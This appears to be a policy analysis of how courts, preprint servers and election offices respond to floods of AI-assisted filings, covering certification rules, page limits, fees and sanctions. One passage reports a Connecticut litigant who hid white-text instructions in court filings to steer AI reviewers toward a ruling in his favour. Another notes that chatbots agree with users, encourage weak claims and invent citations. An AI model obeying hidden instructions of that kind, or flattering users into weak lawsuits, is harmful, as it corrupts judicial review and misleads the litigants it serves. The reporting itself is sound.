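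A $100 fee is a small expense for a rich laboratory but can be a large one for a researcher without a grant, particularly in a poorer country. IJCAI's waiver covers a newcomer who writes alone, but not a student whose supervisor is also an author on another submission, so the student or the research group has to pay.

STOC's rules don't require a fee, but they give reviewers more ways to be influenced by who the author is. Naito warns that overloaded reviewers may judge work by its author's affiliation or reputation, and STOC's reviewers can now see both. Someone who is nervous, has a speech impairment or speaks limited English may also give a poor talk about an excellent paper. Authors can email the committee chair to ask for an exception, but they have to know they need one and be willing to explain why.

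arXiv also now requires an English version of every paper, partly because moderators can't assess work in languages they don't read. Physics Today reports that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, a record for the server.

Leaving submissions unlimited would hurt newcomers as well. Dietterich says moderators' workload can delay good papers by days or weeks, and researchers not yet known in the field have fewer other ways to get their work noticed while it waits.

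## US federal courts: signed certifications, page limits and loss of electronic filing

US federal courts have much less freedom to limit submissions than a magazine or a preprint server. An author who reaches arXiv's cap can post the next paper a month later, but a person turned away by a court may have no other way to contest a foreclosure or a dismissal from work. People have had a statutory right to bring a federal case without a lawyer since 1789, and a court can't stop accepting cases when too many people use that right. Under *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), judges must also read these litigants' filings generously, overlooking technical defects to find the underlying claim.

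Shah and Levy (2026) begin *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* with *Clarkesworld*'s closure to submissions. They point out that a magazine can hire more editors, but only Congress can add federal judges.

### More cases without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They matched these cases to 46 million docket entries, which are the court's records of motions, orders and other events in a case. They also ran 200 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from each calendar year since 2019 through Pangram, the AI-text detector that *Organization Science* used.

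| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases | Complaints that Pangram flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022 only) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The first two columns of figures use fiscal years, which end in September. The number of cases with lawyers barely changed. The rise in cases without lawyers came almost entirely from plaintiffs, and in all but six states the 2025 count was above the highest annual count before AI. The rise was concentrated in types of case where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit. The number of patent and securities cases hardly changed.

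Each case also produces more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of the increase came from having more cases, but entries per case also rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers on both sides grew too, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, probably because lawyers also use AI.

The courts have not visibly slowed. About the same share of self-represented cases finish within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges dismissed about 63% of those cases after AI arrived, up from 60% before. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and plaintiffs without lawyers still won less than 1% of the time. Cases that take longer than 180 days could turn out differently.

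### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect. Everyone gained access to chatbots at the same time, so the study has no comparison group. Its only baseline is the two decades in which the self-represented share stayed near 11%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that AI is still given too much weight as an explanation for the rise in self-represented filings. Filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as households fell further into debt. In 2025 the federal government also dropped many of the consumer protection and civil rights cases it used to bring on people's behalf, which left individuals to sue for themselves. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said that nobody has yet shown that AI brings cases to court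 that would not otherwise have been filed.

Debt explains only part of the pattern. People who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, though some sue first, for instance to stop a foreclosure. But the number of cases with a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896, while the number with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled. The government's retreat may have added to the jump in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024.

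The Great Recession, which began in 2007, also brought more people to court without lawyers. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42% increase between 2008 and 2012, while Tashea cites official figures of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Both increases are well below that of 2025, when the number of cases was 79% above its long-run average.

The detector results fit an AI explanation better for 2025 than for 2023. The extra self-represented cases in 2025 made up about 7% of all civil cases, and Pangram flagged 10.5% of complaints, so AI drafting was common enough to account for them. In 2023 the extra cases made up about 1.7% of the total, but Pangram flagged only 1% of complaints. Something else probably contributed to the early rise, unless many people used chatbots for advice but wrote the complaints themselves.

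Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because they wrongly flag non-native English speakers and nobody had tested Pangram on legal text. In such a test, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. But those complaints came from an archive with relatively few self-represented cases, so they are weak evidence of how Pangram treats people who write English as a second language. The 18% figure for 2026 is based on only 200 complaints, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

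### What AI-drafted complaints look like

Cohen-Sasson's separate study of about 2.8 million federal cases, *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same increase, from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. The share was almost flat before ChatGPT, then rose by about three percentage points a year, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

He then examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants, mostly to see how AI-drafted ones fared. He scored each text on three features rather than using a commercial detector: how much sentence length varied, how often it used words that chatbots favour, and how varied its vocabulary was. He flagged complaints with a high combined score. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so he subtracted them and estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints written without a court's standard form showed signs of AI drafting.

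| Recent complaints written without a form | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Judge dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work than the others but did worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests that judges need a specific account of what happened to someone, which chatbots write less easily than fluent legal prose. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may encourage people to sue over weak claims that a lawyer would advise them to drop. He told Law360 Pulse that the effort of drafting had been a "friction filter" that kept some weak cases out.

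The comparison covers only civil rights and "other statutory" cases that had already ended. Quick dismissals are over-represented among recent cases, though this affects both columns. People with weak cases may also be more likely to use AI, because lawyers have already turned them down. The difference in win rates was too small to tell apart from chance.

### A fee that didn't stop them

Federal courts charge $405 to file a civil case, about twice the median fee in state courts, and people who can't afford it can ask for a waiver. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Based on these shares and his filing counts, people who paid the fee account for about three quarters of the increase in self-represented cases.

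Before chatbots, the main cost of suing was the plaintiff's time, not the filing fee. Suppose that writing a complaint took 30 hours at $20 an hour. With the $405 fee, filing cost $1,005. If a chatbot cuts the writing to two hours, the total falls to $445, and the court would have to more than double its fee to restore the old cost. The fee also covers the whole case, so a plaintiff pays nothing more to file a fiftieth motion.

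The $405 filing fee does little to deter people whose cases are worth a lot to them, as filings in Vermont show. The federal court there received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022, then 307 in fiscal 2023 and 1,121 in 2024. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants whose applications, often for green cards or citizenship, had long been pending at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. They asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a duty, in this case deciding the application.

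Applicants had been sharing instructions online since 2023. One widely read Reddit guide from December 2024 advised people to draft the writ with Microsoft Copilot, pay a lawyer $150 to improve it and file in Vermont, where the court was small and fast. With the filing fee, this costs $555, which is cheap if it ends a two-year wait.

These filers are many separate individuals, each with a real application and a real delay. Identity checks and limits per person would stop none of them, and a higher fee would mainly stop the poorer ones. The number of cases would fall if the agency decided applications faster. Vermont alone doesn't explain the national trend, because excluding it lowers the 2024 self-represented share by only about half a percentage point.

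### Certificates for every filer

Judges have mostly responded by requiring the person who files a document to vouch for it. State courts in Florida went furthest. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit, which covers Miami-Dade County, issued an order on 19 May 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) required anyone who drafted a filing with generative AI to disclose it and certify that they had "read and verified the accuracy of every citation". The requirement didn't apply to AI used for routine research or grammar corrections. Penalties ranged from losing the filing to losing the case. The Seventeenth Circuit, in neighbouring Broward County, issued a matching order.

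The new orders lasted less than four weeks. On 28 May the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), called such local rules reasonable but said they had created a "patchwork" of obligations. From 15 June it barred local courts from requiring disclosure or certification. Instead, a statewide rule treats every signature as a statement that the legal authorities in the document exist and that the signer has cited them accurately, whether or not the signer used AI.

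Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma's *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026) says this includes people without lawyers. Some federal judges have added requirements. According to *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*, Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose AI use and certify their citations, while the chief judge of a Texas district only reminded everyone of the existing duty.

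### Whether a certificate reduces volume

A signed certificate takes more time from careful filers than from careless ones. Checking 20 citations at ten minutes each takes more than three hours, while signing without checking takes a few seconds. The certificate can therefore discourage careless filing only if filers expect a court to catch and punish them.

Fines have been unlikely so far. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported in March 2026 that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had been fined. If a fifth of the 41,490 self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 involved AI drafting, and all 24 fines came from those cases, about one in 350 led to a fine. At $5,000 per fine, that averages about $14 a case. The risk is higher for people who cite invented cases, and it is growing. A database of rulings on AI misuse recorded 52 in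 February 2026, up from two in February 2025.

Nobody has published a comparison of filings before and after a court introduced certificates, and Florida's orders ended too soon to provide one. There is weak evidence that certificates may not reduce filings. Shah and Levy write that most federal district courts now require attorneys to certify whether they used AI, but docket entries per case still rose by 23% in cases with lawyers.

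Certificates are more useful for assigning blame than for saving judges work. A person who has signed one can't easily claim not to have known that chatbots invent cases, which makes a penalty easier to justify. But the judge still has to check the citations, because a false one could end up in a ruling. Since signing a filing already makes the signer responsible, a separate certificate mostly serves as a warning. The requirement also creates a new risk. Under the Miami order, a judge could throw out a good case because the person filing it forgot to mention ChatGPT.

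### Limits on length

Page limits reduce what a judge has to read, even if they discourage nobody from filing, and they are among the few steps that deal with long submissions. In January 2026 Judge Brian Murphy in Massachusetts ruled on a self-represented plaintiff's complaint of more than 100 pages. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lest We All Drown in a Sea of Slop* (2026), he pointed to Rule 8, which requires a complaint to be "short" and "plain" whoever writes it. PulseAugur's *Judge limits AI-generated motions to four pages due to frivolous arguments* describes a much tighter limit of four pages for most new motions, but it is a machine-written summary that names neither the judge nor the court.

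A chatbot can easily shorten a motion, so its user can meet a page limit with almost no effort. Page limits also don't restrict the number of motions, so a litigant could still file 200 pages as 50 four-page motions. A strict limit is probably hardest on people who write without AI or a lawyer and don't know which facts matter.

### Orders against one litigant

Courts have also imposed extra steps on individuals who misused the process. These orders don't burden anyone else, but a court can issue one only after it has dealt with the bad filings.

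In *Obi v. Cook County*, a federal judge in Chicago struck out a self-represented plaintiff's motion for breaking the court's rule on length and fined her $9,750 over AI-invented material (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for "Egregious, Repeated, and Ongoing" AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a version of the decision with a $5,000 fine. In *Hanson*, a Colorado case, the court struck out the plaintiffs' problematic filings and required a detailed certificate with any future ones (*AI sanction cases archive*, 2025). The certificate makes more sense there than as a general rule, because the court already knew that these plaintiffs didn't check their citations.

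A Connecticut state judge took away a litigant's access to electronic filing. QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* describes how Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical company, hid instructions for AI systems in documents he filed in summer 2026. The instructions were in tiny white text that software could read but people couldn't see, and they directed any AI system reviewing the documents to produce a result in his favour. After the court warned the parties about hidden text, he filed more of it and later said he had done so as a joke.

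Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to file everything on paper, in person, at the clerk's office. He has to make a trip for each filing, but can continue his case and may still use AI to write. The order fits the offence closely, because white text doesn't show up on a printed page, so a scanner can't pick it up. Spader called it "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct". Requiring paper from everyone would stop the same trick but be much harder on litigants who live far from the court, can't take time off or have a disability.

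The harshest order came from Minnesota, where Donald Sauve sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, which draws on a New York Times report, says that his first complaint was handwritten and asked for $275,000. A judge dismissed it within a month for lack of federal jurisdiction. Three months later Sauve filed another, typed with help from ChatGPT and Claude, along with 50 additional filings. Court staff had to enter each of them in the public docket. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling and ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional notice".

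This reduces volume because the court no longer has to read anything Sauve sends, but nobody will notice if he ever sends something with merit. Under a milder version, a clerk or magistrate judge would read the first page and reject anything that repeats the dismissed claim.

Orders like these can restrain a few people who take up a lot of a court's time, but not thousands of people who each bring a first case, so they can't do much about the overall rise. Most flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came from people who had not appeared in his sample before. In a preliminary analysis, Shah and Levy also found that existing litigants were filing more often, but new ones accounted for much more of the growth.

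### Threat and promise

Schiltz told the New York Times that the trend was "an existential threat to the federal courts". The Decoder also quotes federal appeals judge Michael Scudder, who sees "great promise" in AI for people who can't afford a lawyer or represent themselves well.

Some evidence supports Scudder's view. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son, and none would take the cases. He and his son drafted the lawsuits with AI and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them, according to Law360 Pulse. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that a father who wrote his filings with help from ChatGPT won an order from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor in a child custody dispute. Two successes don't show how often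 AI helps, and the overall win rate hasn't moved. But settlements reached within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and some of those plaintiffs probably received something they would not have got without suing.

Some judges also find AI-drafted filings easier to handle. In *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, Kim (2026) reports that Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those that litigants write themselves, some of which are in barely legible handwriting. She still has to watch for invented cases. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, sees a different problem. In settlement talks, she had to explain to a plaintiff who had slipped in a shop why the claim was worth far less than the $700,000 that ChatGPT had apparently suggested.

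With 158% more docket entries per court from self-represented cases, clearer writing would offset the extra volume only if it cut the time judges and their staff spend on each entry by about 60%.

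## German social courts: a proposed fee for urgent applications

People who claim benefits in Germany's social courts pay no court fee and need no lawyer, whereas a plaintiff in a US federal court pays $405 or asks for a waiver. The social courts review decisions by public authorities on basic income support, pensions, health and accident insurance, long-term care, disability status and parental benefit. Many of the people who sue there have very little money, so the law keeps the procedure free and simple. In November 2026, after a surge in urgent applications that judges attribute largely to chatbots, the justice ministers of the German states called for countermeasures, which could include a fee.

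An urgent application asks a judge for a provisional order because the applicant can't wait for a judgment. In a typical case, a jobcentre, the office that pays basic income support, has stopped the applicant's payments. At the social court in Duisburg, lawsuits took an average of 13.65 months in 2025 and urgent cases 1.65 months, according to the court's annual report (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026). The judge must be almost certain that the claim is valid in a lawsuit, but in an urgent case it only has to be more likely than not. The applicant in an urgent case must also show why the matter can't wait.

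### How much urgent cases have risen

The published figures cover different places, periods and kinds of case. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) takes its numbers from a survey by the judges' magazine Deutsche Richterzeitung. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, gives a figure for Germany's most populous state. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) quotes a joint statement by the welfare groups Tacheles and Sanktionsfrei and the lawyers' association RAV.

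| Where | Kind of case | Period | Rise on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duisburg | All urgent cases | 2025 | 53% (705 to 1,080) |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | All urgent cases | 2025 | 55% |
| Germany, magazine survey | All urgent cases | 2025 | 47% |
| Germany, magazine survey | Ordinary lawsuits | 2025 | 10% |
| Germany | Urgent cases against jobcentres | January to July 2026 | 125% |
| Germany | Lawsuits against jobcentres | January to July 2026 | 19% |

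The 47% figure appeared in November 2026 but describes 2025. The 125% figure is more recent but covers only urgent cases against jobcentres, leaving out areas such as pensions and health insurance. Those cases rose in all 16 states and more than doubled in twelve. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026) reported in July that urgent cases in Baden-Württemberg had risen by almost 60%.

These percentages start from a low base. The number of new social court cases a year fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to the welfare association VdK (2026), which blames run-down courts and a loss of trust in them. Duisburg received 1,273 urgent applications about basic income in 2016, 503 in 2024 and 728 in 2025. Its total number of new cases fell from 13,343 in 2016 to 10,850 in 2025.

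However, the court now has fewer judges to deal with them, the equivalent of 29.4 full-time judges in 2025, down from 33.3 in 2020. New cases per judge rose by 21% in 2025, although the total rose by only 13%. The judges issued 387 rulings in urgent cases, up from 246, while full judgments fell from 636 to 574. This fits the complaint that urgent cases take time away from the others. But the average lawsuit got about a month shorter, so the delays that judges fear had not yet appeared in Duisburg's 2025 figures.

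### AI and other causes

Sozialgericht Duisburg attributes the rise, which began in the second half of 2025, mainly to AI. Many of the applicants had no lawyer. The court says that people use free chatbots to get around language barriers or because they can't find a lawyer who specialises in social law. Sell reports that the number of these specialists has been falling for years. Low fees help explain the decline. A lawyer earns about 515 euros including tax for an average urgent case without a hearing, and 42 euros for an initial consultation under the state's legal advice scheme.

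Nobody has measured how many of the applications were written with AI. Walsroder Zeitung reports that judges in Hanover, Kiel, Dresden, Leipzig and Schleswig are all seeing more AI-written applications, but the courts don't count them. ChatGPT had been available for more than two and a half years before the number of applications in Duisburg jumped, so its arrival alone can't explain the timing. Wider use or chatbots that give more confident legal advice might explain it.

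Some of the rise has nothing to do with AI. Duisburg's urgent cases about social assistance, which is separate from basic income support, doubled in 2025. Many disputes in that field, mostly in urgent proceedings, were about assistants for disabled children in nurseries, because a regional authority had changed how it approved them. The study behind the welfare groups' figures lists growing financial pressure on people with low incomes as a possible cause of the rise in cases against jobcentres. Helena Steinhaus of Sanktionsfrei says that jobcentres now make much harsher decisions and that her group regularly keeps people from becoming homeless.

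Germany has since replaced its basic income scheme, Bürgergeld, with a stricter one. On 1 November 2026 the newspaper taz described a father who, under the new rules, no longer received money for his children. The new scheme can't have caused the rise in 2025, but it may have contributed to later increases.

Formal objections to jobcentre decisions, which people normally have to make before they can sue, rose by 31% in the first seven months of 2026, much less than urgent cases. If harsher decisions alone explained the rise in urgent cases, objections should have risen more, unless the decisions had become more drastic without becoming much more common. A chatbot that recommends an urgent application to anyone who is short of money would also make urgent cases rise faster than objections.

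According to the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, chatbots sometimes advise people to file an urgent application before they have applied to the jobcentre. They also often fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before they can receive unemployment benefit. Some applicants leave the whole case to the chatbot and so ignore the judge's requests for documents. These people may well be entitled to money but lose time by asking the wrong office for it.

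### What the judges have to read

*Justiz im Wandel* (2026), the magazine of the Hesse judges' association (Richterbund Hessen), describes AI-written claims that cite wrong or invented court rulings and make many requests, some of which contradict each other or don't exist in German procedure. The Walsroder Zeitung reports that applications often run to 20 pages or more.

According to the Hessian judges, most of these cases currently fail, but the courts still have to examine each one carefully. Social courts traditionally interpret an unclear claim in the way that helps the claimant most, much as US judges must read filings by self-represented litigants generously. Using AI doesn't make a claim inadmissible if the claimant takes responsibility for its content. People almost always file the AI-written claims as urgent applications too, so courts handle them before older lawsuits. A weak urgent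 application therefore delays other claimants, perhaps including someone who has waited a year for a ruling on a disability pension.

Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, has also warned that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts. The headline of her August interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, refers to AI-written filings "that lead nowhere".

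### What the ministers have proposed

On 17 November 2026, Die Sachsen News (*Bericht*, 2026) reported that Saxony's justice minister, Constanze Geiert, was considering a fee for social court claims. She said the courts were overloaded and some claims ran to 300 pages. A flat fee would be the same for a claim of any length, so it would not discourage long ones.

The justice ministers of all the states met in Hamburg the same week and called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications. On 20 November, taz reported that a *Schutzgebühr*, or protective fee, was possible. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes the plan as one to examine an *Eigenbeteiligung*, under which applicants would pay part of the cost themselves. The Walsroder Zeitung's headline, however, called the fee "planned".

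The ministers' resolutions aren't binding, though Schebitz notes that the federal justice ministry often follows them. Federal law makes the social courts free for people claiming benefits, so the federal parliament would have to change that law to introduce a fee. As of early December 2026, there is no fee.

The ministers had already tried to relieve the social courts a year earlier, in a resolution of November 2025 (Justizministerkonferenz, 2025). It concerned a rule that lets people ask an authority to review a benefit decision that has become final. If the authority refuses, they can sue over the refusal, so the same dispute can return to court. The ministers wanted the federal government to consider requiring reasons for such a request, setting a time limit, or ruling it out once a court has decided the matter. These limits would affect only people who reopen old decisions, whereas a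 fee for urgent applications would affect everyone whose payments stop.

In June 2026, the Neue Richter*innenvereinigung proposed a different measure, an online service to help people file urgent applications and lawsuits, modelled on pilot projects in the civil courts. The service could ask whether applicants have already applied to the jobcentre and which documents they have. This would prevent some mistaken applications without charging anyone and make the remaining ones shorter. It might also attract more applicants, because filing would become even easier.

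### Who a fee would keep out

The usual reasoning about fees works badly here. Suppose a jobcentre stops paying a single adult the standard rate of 563 euros a month, and an urgent order would restore three months of payments, or 1,689 euros. An application with a 5% chance of success is then worth about 84 euros on average. A 30-euro fee wouldn't deter this applicant if they had the money, and a fee high enough to do so, above 84 euros, would take more than a seventh of the monthly rate. Someone with a very strong case but no money couldn't pay either fee.

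An exemption for poor people would avoid this, but nearly everyone who sues a jobcentre is poor, so the exemption would cover most of the cases the fee is meant to reduce. Legal aid in Germany excludes hopeless cases by requiring a reasonable prospect of success, but a judge has to read the application to decide that, which is the work the fee is supposed to save.

Charging people only after they lose would keep the courts open to those without cash, but the courts would have to collect small sums from people whose income German law largely protects from creditors. Judges can already impose costs on someone who continues an abusive case after a warning. This is fairer than a general fee, but it happens after the court has done most of the work.

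The welfare groups mainly argue that many claims are justified. About one in three of the lawsuits completed against jobcentres in 2025 led to a full or partial correction of the decision, as did between a quarter and a third of objections. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because of a mistake or omission by the authority. A fee would therefore make some people pay to have an official's error corrected.

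However, the one-in-three figure covers ordinary lawsuits, while the ministers want to reduce urgent applications. Many of the lawsuits completed in 2025 also began before the surge. AI-written urgent applications may succeed much less often, as the Hessian judges suggest, but their observation that most of these cases fail doesn't prove it, because about two thirds of the ordinary lawsuits failed too. To settle this, the courts would have to publish success rates for urgent cases before and after mid-2025.

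### The British experiment with tribunal fees

Britain tried charging fees in its previously free employment tribunals, which hear disputes over unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. From July 2013, taking a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, to a hearing cost a worker £390 in total, and a more complex claim cost £1,200. The government wanted to move costs from taxpayers to users, encourage settlements and discourage weak claims. People with low incomes and few savings could apply for a reduction, but far fewer received one than the government had forecast.

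Claims fell steeply within months and stayed low. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) put the long-term fall at 66% to 70%. After the court struck down the fees that July, claims by individual workers more than doubled within a year. Because claims fell when the fees began and rose when they ended, the fees were very likely the main cause of the fall.

The judgment found that the share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees than before, and the share of unsuccessful claims was higher. If fees had mostly removed weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. Success rates also depend on which cases settle, and employers had a reason to delay an offer until they saw whether the worker would pay. Even so, nothing in the figures suggests that the fees singled out weak claims.

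Small claims fell more than large ones. A worker owed £400 in wages had to pay £390 to recover it. The tribunal could order a losing employer to repay the fee, but the worker had to pay first and hope the employer would comply. A £20,000 discrimination claim with only a 10% chance of success was still worth bringing, because its expected value of £2,000 exceeded the £1,200 fee. The fee therefore filtered claims by their size and the claimant's savings, which are poor guides to who is right.

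The Supreme Court held that the fees were unlawful because they prevented access to justice. It considered a fee unaffordable if people on low to middle incomes can pay it only by giving up ordinary and reasonable spending. It also found that even an affordable fee may block access if it makes bringing a claim "futile or irrational". The judges added that tribunals benefit people who never use them, because employers obey the law partly for fear of being sued. Jobcentres, too, obey the law partly because their decisions may end up before a judge.

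British judgments don't bind German courts, and most other German courts charge fees, so a fee isn't unconstitutional in itself. But Article 19(4) of the German constitution guarantees access to the courts for anyone whose rights a public authority has violated. Basic income support is meant to cover only what a person needs to live on, so even a small fee would cut into a recipient's essential spending. The British fees were much higher than anything likely in Germany, so their effect doesn't show how many people a 20-euro fee would deter. Still, it is a strong reason to doubt that the people deterred would mostly have bad cases.

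### The Berlin mailbox ruling

A German court has also upheld a restriction on a man who sent far too many documents through "Mein Justizpostfach", a free official mailbox for sending documents to courts in Germany. According to beck-aktuell's *"Mein Justizpostfach": 800 Seiten pro Tag sind übertrieben* (2026), he sent the Berlin social court 182,268 pages between October 2025 and June 2026, in 2,841 messages with 26,456 attachments. Many of them concerned cases at other courts, and he relied on the Berlin court to forward them. At two minutes a page, reading everything would have taken about 6,000 hours, or more than three years of a full-time judge's work. He may not have needed AI, because anyone can attach the same files repeatedly.

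The court's president announced that staff would no longer read or forward his abusive messages, and the social court in Cottbus did the same. The man complained unsuccessfully to Berlin's constitutional court and the Federal Constitutional Court, then asked Berlin's administrative court for an urgent order. It rejected his request on 28 October 2026, as beck-aktuell reported on 18 November. The judges held that he still had effective access to justice because he could write by post, as everyone had done for decades. They also said that the courts would continue to protect his rights if he contacted them in a way that wasn't abusive.

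The ruling resembles the Connecticut order that made one litigant file on paper. Filing by post brings back a cost for every page, and printing 182,268 pages at five cents each would cost more than 9,000 euros before postage. The ruling does little harm to the man's legitimate cases, as long as he remembers to post anything with a deadline.

The same step would do little about the rise in urgent cases, which comes from many individual filers. Printing and posting a 20-page application costs less than three euros, and the court would have to scan it.

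## Elections and public comments: sworn statements, identity checks and presence

A voter whom officials wrongly turn away on election day loses that vote for good, whereas a German benefits claimant whose urgent application fails can still bring an ordinary lawsuit. Election offices also have a fixed deadline, so a flood of paperwork in October takes staff away from running the election.

### Where automation can reach an election

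Someone could try to flood an American election office with voter registrations, requests for absentee ballots (which voters fill in at home), challenges to other people's registrations, or votes.

False voter registrations and ballot requests are easy to send, because many states accept both online, but they achieve little on their own. Since 2002 federal law has made states compare new registrations with driving licence or Social Security records, which exposes most invented people. A ballot that somebody else requests still needs the voter's signature, which most states check. In 2012 a computer program sent Miami-Dade County in Florida more than 2,500 false ballot requests, and the county's software flagged them because they arrived so close together. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, points to VoteShield, a database used to find unusual patterns in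 voter records and ballot requests. If a voter's record is wrong, the voter can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm that the voter is eligible.

A vote cast in person on paper is the hardest of the four to multiply. A poll worker finds the voter's name on a list, marks it off and hands over one ballot. To add 1,000 votes, a fraudster would need 1,000 registered names whose owners weren't going to vote, and someone to queue under each name. At half an hour per vote, that would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working a 12-hour polling day, each committing a crime in front of witnesses every half hour. AI doesn't reduce the time spent queuing. Paper also protects the count, because officials can recount the ballots by hand if they suspect the software. Norden (2024), in *Some Good News for Donald Trump*, expected voters to cast about 98% of that year's votes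 on paper, although this includes ballots sent by post.

Voter challenges are much easier to file in bulk, because the sender makes a claim about somebody else. One person can lawfully challenge thousands of voters under his own name, and those voters and the county have to deal with the consequences.

### Mass challenges in Georgia

Any registered voter in Georgia can challenge another voter in the same county. The county must notify the challenged voter and hold a hearing if the challenge is to the registration itself. According to ProPublica, challengers used to know something about the voter personally, for example that a relative still on the rolls had died. Then a Texas group, True the Vote, challenged 364,000 Georgia voters before the two US Senate runoffs of January 2021. Later that year the state legislature made explicit that one person may challenge any number of voters.

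ProPublica obtained the records of 30 of the state's 159 counties, including the 20 most populous, and counted about 100,000 challenges under the 2021 law. Six activists had filed about 89,000 of them. One of the six, Frank Schneider, a retired finance executive, filed more than 31,500. He began with 13 in March 2022, then filed 507 in April and nearly 15,800 in October.

Software makes this possible by comparing the voter rolls with lists such as the postal service's change-of-address notices. EagleAI, a program by the retired doctor Rick Richards, produces lists of suspect registrations with a few keystrokes, according to The Current's *New software is designed to challenge voter rolls* (2024). Matching lists doesn't require a chatbot, and Schneider sent his largest batch a month before ChatGPT came out.

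Counties have rejected nearly all of these challenges. AP's *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* (2024) surveyed 45 counties. Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026) summarises the results of the Brennan Center's records requests to 42 public bodies in nine states.

| Where and when | Challenges | Upheld | Source |
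|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Georgia counties, 2021 to mid-2023 | About 100,000 | About 11,100 (11%) | ProPublica |
| 45 Georgia counties, July to October 2024 | Over 63,000 | Fewer than 800 (about 1%) | AP |
| Nine states, 2024 | At least 185,232 | At least 5,477 (3%) | Colorado Newsline |

A county can uphold a challenge and still keep the voter on the rolls. Of the 11,100 upheld challenges that ProPublica counted, at least 8,700 ended with the voter marked "challenged", which can force them to use a provisional ballot. The Brennan Center's national total is probably too low, since some offices refused to give it records or sent incomplete ones.

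AP found that most of the targeted voters seemed to have moved away, although only 1% of the challenges succeeded. Counties rejected the challenges largely because federal law sets a slow procedure for removing voters who move. An office may cancel such a registration only if the voter doesn't answer a letter and then misses two federal general elections, and it can't remove voters systematically in the last 90 days before a federal election. Challengers think this leaves too many outdated names on the rolls. Mike Coan, executive director of the State Election Board, called their work "a free public service for our state".

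Georgia was already doing most of the work of finding outdated registrations. In 2023 the state contacted about 875,000 voters who had moved or had not voted for years, more than a hundred times the number activists successfully challenged in 2024. ProPublica found that challenges corrected some errors sooner than routine maintenance would have, but officials in several counties knew of no challenge that had led to a successful fraud prosecution.

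### Who does the work

One batch of more than 37,000 voter challenges in Gwinnett County kept five to ten employees busy all day, six days a week, for several weeks. It led to no findings of ineligible voters, according to the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a voting rights group that opposes mass challenges.

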